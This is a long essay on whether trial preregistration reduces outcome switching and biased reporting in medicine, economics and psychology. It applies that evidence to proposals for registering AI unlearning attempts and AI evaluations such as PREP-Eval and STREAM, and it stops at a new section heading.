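Most researchers who study outcome switching only count the discrepancies, but Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, also tried to get each one corrected. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each trial's published outcomes with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, in the registry entry from before that date. One researcher made the comparison, a second checked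 it, and a senior clinician repeated it. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, and otherwise sent the journal a letter for publication.

Fifty-eight of the 67 trials needed a correction letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also added 5.4 outcomes without disclosing that they were not in the plan.

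| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The figure of 58 somewhat overstates the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The New England Journal's papers correctly reported all but one of their primary outcomes, yet 20 of its 22 trials needed a letter. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether any discrepancy could harm patients. The primary outcomes are more worrying, since about one in five trials left out at least one entirely.

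Journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The BMJ printed none, but it posted both letters it received on its website and formally corrected one trial. The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted, by which time many doctors would already have read the original papers.

### What the editors and researchers said

The New England Journal's editors told Goldacre and colleagues that "any interested reader" could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. This was possible, but each comparison took the team between one and seven hours. Editors at both the New England Journal and JAMA said they lacked space for every planned outcome, yet papers in both journals reported several unplanned ones. JAMA's editors added that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries.

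Editors at the Annals argued that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans sometimes need to change, but Goldacre and colleagues were using CONSORT, widely adopted trial-reporting guidelines that let researchers change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change in the paper. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, though the New England Journal replied that it had never required authors to comply.

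Some disputes were about facts. The New England Journal's editors insisted that a hepatitis C paper included an outcome that the team had marked as missing. The planned outcome was the level of virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the editors pointed to the result for the fourth week of treatment. If journal editors can confuse the two, an ordinary reader has little chance of noticing the discrepancy.

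Twenty teams of researchers also replied to the published letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were judging replies to their own criticism, so their verdict deserves some caution, but anyone can check their coding sheets and correspondence online. They know of two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

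In one fairly good reply, the team behind a blood pressure trial said it had fixed its outcomes before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. Researchers who can't see the results can't pick the outcomes that look best, so a change made at that stage is much less suspicious. But the team had registered one set of outcomes in February 2015 and another in July, neither of which matched its June protocol, and readers needed the paper to explain why. Unlearning developers could rarely use this defence, since engineers normally see a model's scores as soon as they test it.

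Another team said it would publish some of the missing outcomes later and that its paper had mentioned this. Goldacre and colleagues could not find the statement in the paper and wrote again to ask where it was. They received no answer, and the journal did not publish their second letter.

### Who checks, and who can insist on a correction

Registries gave Goldacre and colleagues much of the evidence they needed to detect switched outcomes. But registries had no power to make anyone correct a paper, and the editors who did have that power mostly chose not to use it. A register of unlearning attempts would have the same weakness unless someone had the job of comparing each plan with the results and the power to act on what they found.

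Showing peer reviewers and editors what a trial registered doesn't seem to be enough to stop outcomes from being switched. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment at 13 medical journals, described in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. Each journal began with its usual practice, then switched at a randomly assigned time to giving peer reviewers a sheet, also visible to editors, with the trial's registration date and registered primary outcomes. Among published papers, 38% had a primary outcome that matched a clear, advance registration under the usual practice, compared with 40% with the sheet. After adjustment, the estimated effect was slightly negative, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit.

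Reviewers may have ignored the sheet because nobody had asked them to use it. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a small study of 21 manuscripts at two journals, in which a reviewer's only job was to compare the registration with the manuscript before publication and list what the authors should fix or disclose. The authors dealt with most of the comments. The study had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was editor-in-chief of the journal that supplied 18 of the manuscripts. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method reduces outcome switching.

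The study did show that checking can be much faster. The reviewers first used a checklist covering 18 aspects of each study, which took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial registration. They then replaced it with eight questions aimed at the most important discrepancies, and the median fell to 28 minutes.

Language models can now do much of this work for very little money. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used three OpenAI models to compare registered outcomes with the results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The method detected 97% of outcome changes, and 95% of the changes it flagged were real. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model, so checking as many trials as COMPare did would cost at most about $120. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave the comparison to readers, although journal articles may be harder to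 check because they are less uniform than registry entries.

The FDA is in a stronger position than a journal's critics because it has the original plan and decides whether the company can sell the drug. A company could publish a negative antidepressant trial as a success, but that did not change the FDA's verdict. A regulator that issued certificates for unlearning could likewise judge each attempt by its registered primary outcome, regardless of what the developer said elsewhere.

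It would still have to decide how much weight to give the failures. The FDA knew about all five failed vilazodone trials and approved the drug anyway, based on two successful ones. That may have been reasonable, since three of the failed trials tested only doses of 20 mg or less, and both successful trials used 40 mg. But doctors who relied on journals would have seen only the two successful trials.

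## Do registered studies report fewer successes because they were registered?

Registered studies often report fewer successes than unregistered ones, but nobody has shown how much of the difference registration causes. Researchers and their sponsors have usually chosen whether to register, so the two groups may differ in many other ways. The difference tends to be small or absent where a registration gives little detail about the analysis, and larger where researchers commit to a detailed plan that someone else reviews.

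It matters why registered studies report fewer successes, because the strong form of the proposal would make registration compulsory for unlearning attempts. If the only reason is that careful people choose to register, requiring careless developers to register won't make them more careful.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

One of the largest differences appears in US heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

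Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them, and none of the 30 earlier ones. Anything else that changed around 2000 could therefore have caused the drop, a problem statisticians call confounding. Researchers can often adjust for a confounder, but here neither period included both registered and unregistered trials to compare.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. A drug is less likely to succeed against an effective treatment than against a placebo, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely, if anything. Unpublished failures could have inflated the earlier success rate, but only ten of the trials they looked up had no published results. Even if all ten were failures from the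 earlier period, that period's success rate would still have been above 40%.

They also argue that better-run trials should have found more benefits, because such trials contain less random error. This argument is less convincing, since a more precise trial of a useless treatment still shows no benefit.

The later trials also measured different outcomes. Just over half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, had an indirect primary outcome, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. Such outcomes are usually easier to improve than the number of heart attacks or deaths. The lists of trials in the paper suggest that this difference explains little of the drop in successes. Among trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes or deaths, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

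Two other changes are harder to rule out as explanations. Kaplan and Irvin accept that routine heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had started most of the earlier ones themselves.

The best evidence that registration reduced reported successes is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in up to 14 of the 25 trials (56%), almost exactly the earlier rate. Outcome switching could therefore have produced the earlier successes, though this doesn't show that it did.

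The timing of the trials weakens this explanation. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before the published paper, and 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registration there can hardly have influenced how most of these researchers first chose their outcomes, though it may have discouraged them from changing outcomes later.

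Scientific American reported that the researchers thought registration seemed to be the "dominant driver" of the change. The paper, however, describes registration as the explanation most strongly associated with the trend and says that the study's design does not allow conclusions about cause.

### Trials of the same treatment

A fairer comparison is between registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) makes this comparison using meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials that address one question. All the trials had been published since 2006 and compared a treatment with a placebo or with no treatment.

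They measured each treatment's effect with an odds ratio, which here means the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower ratio means a bigger benefit. On average, the odds ratio in trials registered late or not at all was 0.81 times the odds ratio in trials registered in advance.

Suppose 20 in 100 untreated patients relapse, and trials registered in advance find that the treatment reduces this to about 17. The other trials would then find about 14, so the treatment would seem to prevent about six relapses per 100 patients instead of three.

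The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.02, so the true ratio could plausibly be 1, meaning no difference. Only 165 trials could contribute to this comparison. Dechartres and colleagues rightly decided against adding more afterwards, because they would have been doing so in response to their results. The answer therefore remains uncertain.

Comparing trials of the same treatment doesn't remove every difference between them. The median trial with advance registration had 242 patients, while the median unregistered trial had 87. Small trials often report larger effects, so this difference could exaggerate the effect of registration. Company funding could instead hide some of that effect, because companies register in advance more often than other sponsors and also tend to report more favourable results. There were too few trials to adjust for either factor.

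### Trials from the same years

Rasmussen, Lee and Bero (2009) found no such pattern in cancer drug trials. Their paper, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, covered 137 reports on 25 newly approved drugs. Results favoured the new drug in 67% of reports on registered trials and 53% of reports on unregistered ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank after the researchers adjusted for sample size, funding and several features of trial design.

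They suggest that sponsors may have registered the trials they expected to succeed. If so, selection could hide a benefit of registration as easily as create a false one. They also counted a trial as registered if its entry dated from any year before the first publication, so some trials might have been registered after they ended. When they counted every trial with any sign of registration, even a late one, the estimate changed direction but was still far from significant. They concluded that registration does not seem to reduce bias unless sponsors also have to report full results.

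Some later studies do find a difference. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018) looked at trials in ten leading specialist journals. Findings were favourable in 89% of unregistered trials and 64% of registered ones. But the unregistered trials differed in other ways. Of the 47, 38 had fewer than 100 participants, and about half had not assigned patients to treatments at random. Across the whole sample, small and non-randomised trials tended to report more favourable findings.

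The timing of registration made little difference in these journals. Findings were favourable in 69% of trials registered so late that the researchers could already have seen results from their first patients, and in 64% of trials registered earlier. If registration worked mainly by fixing the primary outcome in advance, we would expect a larger gap.

All these studies looked at published trials, so journals had already had a chance to reject the failures. Chong, Imberger and colleagues (2022), in *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, looked at an earlier stage, using 1,070 trials that researchers had presented at conferences. Results were positive in 67% of the trials registered in advance and 73% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias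 and spin?* (2019) also found no significant difference among 169 acupuncture trials.

Registration was much more strongly associated with whether a trial was published. Chong and colleagues found that researchers published 76% of the trials they had registered in advance, compared with 46% of the rest. Among trials with negative results, the figures were 70% and 41%. Journals may have preferred registered trials, or the registered trials may have been better. But registration can evidently coincide with fewer unpublished failures even when the share of successes hardly changes.

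### Results just past the threshold

A low success rate could mean that researchers reported honestly or that their treatments were poor. Economists have a more direct way to look for manipulation. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a test statistic above 1.96 in a standard test. If some of them try different analyses until they cross that line, a practice called p-hacking, there will be too many results just above 1.96 and too few just below it. Hiding results that narrowly miss the line produces the same pattern, but poor treatments would not.

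Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, applied this method to 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Primary outcomes showed a clear jump at the threshold when sponsors registered the trial after it started, but not when they registered it by the start. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, which makes sense because a trial's success doesn't depend on them, so researchers have less reason to manipulate them.

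The difference persisted when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials from the same sponsor, so it can't be explained only by more honest companies registering on time. It also persisted after they accounted for precautions such as independent monitoring of the data. This is some of the best evidence that registration itself helps. Still, a company might register a trial promptly because its most careful team is running it, and Decker and Ottaviani acknowledge that they had nothing close to random assignment.

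Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or the selective publication of significant results. There was less of both among trials registered with an analysis plan.

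In the 2022 working paper by Brodeur and colleagues, the share of results close to the threshold that were significant was about 2 percentage points lower in registered studies than in unregistered ones, a difference well within the range of chance. Among registered studies, that share was about 10 points lower for those with a plan than for those without one. Significant results were about 1.4 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones when researchers had filed a plan, and 2.1 times as likely when they had not.

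Brodeur and colleagues counted any analysis plan that researchers had attached before the trial ended, without judging its quality. They also found no excess of results just above the threshold in registered studies that discussed how large a sample they needed. They had not planned that comparison, and they label it exploratory.

Registration without a full plan was associated with cleaner results in medicine but not in economics. Timing could be one reason, since Decker and Ottaviani required registration by the start of the trial, whereas Brodeur and colleagues accepted it at any point before the end. But when Brodeur and colleagues also required registration by the start, they still found too many results just above the threshold. Only 29 articles met that requirement.

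The number of results probably matters more. The drug trials had about two p-values each for their primary outcomes, and the economics articles had about 51 test statistics each. Naming the main outcome leaves researchers little choice when they have one or two results to report, but a great deal when they have dozens and could calculate each in several ways. Unlearning, with its many tests, settings and seeds, looks more like economics.

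### Accepting a study before the results exist

A Registered Report is a stricter version of preregistration offered by journals. As Pick, Takola and colleagues describe in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect or analyse any data. Peer reviewers look for flaws while they can still be fixed, and the journal then rejects the study or accepts it in principle. Acceptance commits the journal to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan, which reviewers check when the finished paper arrives.

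A positive result therefore no longer improves the chance of publication, which removes one of the main reasons to manipulate results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), more than 300 journals have adopted the format since the journal *Cortex* launched it in 2013. Researchers can add unplanned analyses at the end, but they need the editor's approval to change the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. They found that the first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary articles.

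The 96% is hard to take at face value, because even good psychologists can't be right that often. But the 52-point gap doesn't measure the format's effect, because researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a claim or want to repeat a famous experiment they suspect was wrong. Such studies would fail to support their hypotheses more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible factor in the difference, but they don't rule out others.

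In psychology, the evidence that ordinary preregistration reduces positive results is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, that found fewer positive results in preregistered studies than in other work, but both counted Registered Reports together with ordinary preregistered studies. When *Preregistration in practice* compared only ordinary preregistered studies with others, about 68% of results were positive in both groups, according to Wiseman and Watt (2026) in *Study preregistration*.

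Wiseman and Watt asked whether a register works better when someone reviews the plans. They chose parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, which has had such a register at the University of Edinburgh since 2012. Its administrators check every plan for a confirmatory study (one that tests a claim fixed in advance), and almost every submission has needed revision. Researchers can't change or withdraw the plan once testing has begun. In the registered studies, 16% of the hypotheses succeeded, compared with 47% in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

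Parapsychology also had an early form of Registered Report. *Registered reports* (2019) compared registered and unregistered papers within a single parapsychology journal and found a similar difference, which neither topic nor date seemed to explain.

| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preregistration in practice* | Ordinary preregistration | about 68% | about 68% |
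| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt (parapsychology) | Register that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |
| *Registered reports* (parapsychology) | Early Registered Reports | 8% | 28% |

The rows count results in different ways, so only the two percentages within each row are comparable.

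In medicine, registered trials might fail more often because they test less promising drugs. Parapsychology avoids this problem if psychic powers do not exist, because every hypothesis about them is then equally unpromising and only about 5% of tests should succeed by luck. Any extra successes must then come from mistakes, manipulation or selective reporting, and the registered studies had far fewer of them. Their success rate was still 16%, so some of these problems probably remained.

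The analysis warrants caution because it was exploratory and Watt helped to found the Edinburgh register. Only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies on the register had posted results. Researchers who registered may also have run better experiments, with fewer ways for participants to pick up the right answer by ordinary means.

### Do careful researchers register more often?

Registered studies also tend to be better in other ways. Decker and Ottaviani found that early registration was associated with precautions such as blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. In the meta-analyses that Dechartres and colleagues studied, unregistered trials more often had weak or unclear safeguards against staff influencing which patients received the treatment. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes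 a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers on similar topics and no less original. Early peer review may have improved the Registered Reports, or more rigorous researchers may have chosen the format.

Brodeur and colleagues found little sign that experienced economists or those at top universities registered their studies more often, after allowing for other differences. Studies in the five most prestigious journals, however, were about 25 percentage points more likely to be registered. Experience and employer are poor measures of how careful a researcher is, so more careful researchers may still be more likely to register.

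More demanding forms of registration are generally associated with larger differences. A bare entry makes no detectable difference in economics, an attached plan is associated with less manipulation, and studies with reviewed plans show some of the largest differences. This pattern could arise because the content of a registration matters, but it could also arise from who chooses to register. The more work a registration takes, the more it will put off people who don't intend to follow a plan, so the strictest formats may attract the most careful researchers.

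Two newer approaches reduce this problem without removing it. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial, and Oostrom found signs that preregistration may overcome this bias. The comparison holds the drugs constant, but registration still wasn't randomly assigned.

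The other approach is to study what happened when registration became compulsory, since a rule that covers everyone leaves less room for self-selection. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2015 working paper by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, which compared p-values published before and after medical journals began to require registration and found no evidence of a change near the significance threshold.

That result is discouraging for a compulsory register, but it may be due more to how journals applied the rule than to registration itself. Journals often published trials that had been registered late, and the rule didn't require a full analysis plan. A compulsory register of unlearning attempts could fail in the same way if it let developers file a vague plan after seeing their first scores.

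## Does anything like preregistration already exist for AI evaluations?

Preregistration already exists for AI evaluations, but mostly as advice. Researchers have published protocols, templates and a reporting standard that encourage it, and a few have tried it. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations without lowering their quality. These schemes cover how an evaluation is planned or reported, and none would give a regulator a complete list of a developer's unlearning attempts.

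Most AI researchers have little outside reason to register anything. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that AI conferences and journals don't require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. AI researchers also seldom publish negative results. Medicine was in a similar position until 2005, when journal editors began to refuse unregistered trials.

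### A protocol for planning evaluations

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases:

1. The evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation and what would count as success.
2. They choose and justify their tests, and specify how they will analyse the results.
3. They write a project plan and file everything so far in a time-stamped repository. This is the preregistration.
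4. They run pilot tests, then collect the full data.
5. They carry out the planned analysis and check how robust it is.
6. They draw conclusions and file a final report, which explains every departure from the plan.

Evaluators can change the plan after the pilot tests in phase 4, and again in phase 5 after a first look at the data. This is realistic, since evaluators often discover that a test doesn't work as they expected, but the protection then depends on the final report disclosing the changes. In medicine, few researchers who changed an outcome disclosed the change, so someone would need to compare the final report with the original plan.

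Evaluators can publish the plan or share it privately with a review board or another trusted third party. Privacy makes sense for tests of dangerous biology, but Carro and colleagues argue that public registration also discourages people from registering an evaluation they have already finished. If a reviewer asks for even a small change to the plan, an honest evaluator can make it, but someone who already has the results would have to redo the work. A private registration that nobody reviews lacks this safeguard.

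Carro and colleagues base much of their case on a comparison with medicine. They argue that AI developers have much the same incentive to hide poor results as drug companies do, so AI evaluators should also register their methods in advance.

The comparison of incentives is convincing. The claim that registration works is less convincing, because the medical evidence that it reduces trials going unreported is better than the evidence that it prevents researchers from switching outcomes. Regulators can also demand the plan and results of a drug trial, whereas PREP-Eval is voluntary.

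The paper applies the protocol retrospectively to five existing studies and also to one hypothetical example. These show how to fill in the forms, but they can't show whether registering a plan changes what evaluators report.

PREP-Eval registers evaluations, while the unlearning proposal would register attempts. Carro and colleagues suggest that a developer could name one set of tests for checking progress during development and another for the finished model. A developer with twenty unlearned models could use the first set to choose one and then preregister the chosen model's final test. That would be good practice for the final test and resembles the weaker form of the unlearning proposal, but the developer could keep the other nineteen models' results private.

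### Deciding in advance what would count as dangerous

A developer that fixes its tests in advance can still decide afterwards what the scores mean. In system cards, also called model reports, developers use test results to justify a conclusion about risk. A developer might expect its model to score below human experts on a virology test, find that it scores above them, and then argue that the test was never very important.

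*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. To meet the minimum for one of its 28 criteria, a report must describe what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

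The paper gives the example of an imaginary developer that told British and American government testers in advance what would put its model in a higher risk tier. The model had to meet at least three of five conditions, including scoring above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Because the testers already had this rule, the developer could not raise the threshold after seeing the scores without someone noticing. It could still change its interpretation for a good reason, as long as it disclosed the change.

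Read literally, the STREAM criterion also gives full credit to a developer that explains what would have changed its mind and admits that it didn't preregister anything. This is reasonable because STREAM assesses how clearly developers report their evaluations, but a regulator that wanted developers to preregister would need a stricter rule.

Under STREAM, a report must also list the safeguards that were active during each test, including any unlearning, and state whether the evaluators tried to get around them. But no criterion covers how many unlearning attempts the developer made before settling on one.

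### What developers' reports contain

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available in spring 2025. None met even the minimum requirement for stating what would have changed its conclusion.

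All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it. Even so, OpenAI had set "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Anthropic's report did not clearly state what combination of results would have led to a different overall conclusion. The sample is also small, and old by AI standards, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

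Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to avoid a rigid rule, since evaluation is a young science and a developer may reasonably want to weigh all the evidence together. They therefore ask only for a public list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected, which the developer could later revise. This seems a sensible compromise for judging a model's overall risk. An unlearning claim is narrower, so a developer should find it easier to commit to a pass mark.

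One of their examples shows how much the version of a test can matter. OpenAI gave o3 an early version of a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. The test's creators later ran both models on their recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The creators published their recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI was not hiding a worse result. But a plan that specified only "the virology test" would have allowed either version.

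Developers also change their methods between models. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten trials on a science benchmark. On a maths benchmark, OpenAI took a majority vote among 64 answers for o1 but eight for o3. Using fewer votes normally lowers a score, so OpenAI probably didn't make this change to make o3 look better. Still, without a dated plan, readers can't tell whether a developer chose its method before or after seeing the results.

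Many public results lack far more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published evaluation results into a common format, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so outsiders usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

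Ghosh and colleagues chose not to record plans or pilot runs in their system, leaving those to separate preregistration systems. They wanted to fill in as much as possible from public material, because developers have tended not to adopt schemes that require them to complete new forms. Relying on public material also limits what the system can reveal about selective reporting, since it can't include failed tests that nobody published.

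### Registering before the next model exists

Researchers can test a language model in a few minutes and file a plan after seeing the score, so it is hard to guarantee that they registered the plan before they knew the result.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a method for researchers who use a language model as a measuring tool, for example to classify thousands of documents. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released after registration, so nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model.

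The researchers tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, since public chatbots came later. In the second, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged on which day the person ate fewer calories. The second day was lower in calories in about half of the pairs. A dishonest researcher might want to find many AI-written reviews in the first task, or to show in the second that a diet introduced between the two days had worked.

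Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 14 existing models. They called a result a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026 and later tested six new models. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, was released six days after the registration.

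| Test | Hacks on one model | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Both tasks, from the last model before registration to the first one after | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The method also seemed to preserve real findings. When the researchers resampled the diary data to create a true difference between the days, a run on the next model detected it about as often as a second run on the same model did. Someone who registered on a random day during the period they studied would have waited two weeks on average for the next eligible model.

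The threshold for counting a result as a hack was low, so the percentages should be read with care. In the diary task, a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did. Most of the others may have been little more than noise, which would tend to disappear on a new model. Across all the models, 44 of the 184 usable diary results (24%) counted as hacks. A combination that had produced a hack on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, so choosing it in advance gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage. Choosing a successful combination did help in the review task, where about 12% of all results were hacks but 26% of hacks carried over to the next model.

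The study also deviates slightly from its own registration. GPT-5.4 came out shortly before the researchers registered, but they left it off their list of earlier models. They added it later and disclosed this in a footnote, where they state that the change does not affect the confirmatory analysis. All seven hacks in the last row of the table come from GPT-5.4. If the researchers had used the previous model, GPT-5.3 Chat, there would have been five hacks, and all five would have failed on Grok 4.20. The change therefore made their method look slightly worse, so there is little reason for suspicion. Readers can work this out only because the researchers published a dated plan, disclosed the change and printed every result.

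An unlearning developer couldn't use this method directly, because its claim is about a particular model and it can't substitute the next one. It could apply the same principle by committing to a model and a pass mark before someone else writes the test questions.

### A protocol that students found hard to follow

Registering the method in advance is awkward when developers have to experiment to find one that works, so *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* splits registration into two stages. Before training a model, researchers register what they want to predict, how they will build the test data, how they will measure success and what they will compare the model with. After development but before the final test, they register their chosen method, its settings and random seeds, any changes to the first registration, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

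The first form matters because the definition of the task can decide whether a model looks impressive. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a model predicted with close to 100% accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times. Very few posts reach ten shares, so high accuracy is easy to achieve. When the task was to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

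The six PhD students who tried the protocol had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a measure or to a way of handling the data. One wanted to register two versions of the task. Without also registering a rule for choosing between them, the student could have reported whichever came out better.

One student registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but stuck to the plan because of the protocol. Preregistration should work this way, although the analysis may have been slightly worse as a result.

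Three of the six students would have gone back to the test data after a disappointing score, and two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. All six had just heard an explanation of why preregistration mattered. The study was very small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that a form alone won't stop people from overfitting to a test, even when they mean well.

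In her blog post about the study, Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, is cautiously optimistic that preregistration can help researchers catch their own mistakes, but she warns against treating it as a stamp of good science. She writes that it's "still an honor system", since researchers could lie about whether they had already trained a model or how they had divided the data.

### Disclosing the pilot tests

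A researcher can also use unregistered pilot tests to find out what works, then register a study and follow every rule. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template that covers the pilot stage. It is for behavioural experiments in which language models replace human participants, for example by playing economic games or negotiating with each other.

To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She tested language models in 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of extreme answers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that the models were strongly anchored, weren't anchored at all, or gave estimates that moved away from the number. The researcher could even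 have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the finding was robust.

The template requires researchers to register the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings and the rules for discarding unusable answers. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they must list all of them and report every result. They must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If later steps depend on earlier results, they can register the decision rule instead, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot test exceeds 90%.

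Researchers must also describe their pilot tests, including how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, so Vaccaro doesn't treat extensive pilot testing as misconduct. Readers still need to know about it, because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that happened to give the expected answer.

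This requirement comes closest of all these schemes to what an unlearning register needs. If a developer registered only its twentieth attempt, a similar rule would make it mention the previous nineteen. A regulator could then set a stricter pass mark, but it would have to take the developer's word for the number of attempts and wouldn't learn how the others had failed.

Vaccaro answers several objections, two of which apply equally to unlearning. One, from the economist John Horton and colleagues, is that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense normally stops researchers from trying hundreds of versions. She seems right about the danger, but cheap experiments are also easy for others to repeat, and filing a plan for each one could take longer than running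 it. Unlearning attempts on large models cost much more, so the paperwork would be a smaller share of the work.

The other objection is that AI researchers already share their code, so anyone can check a result by running it again. Shared code lets people reproduce the published version, but it doesn't show which versions the researcher abandoned. Relying on it would also leave busy reviewers to search for those versions, when the researcher already knows what they were.

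### Registers of models

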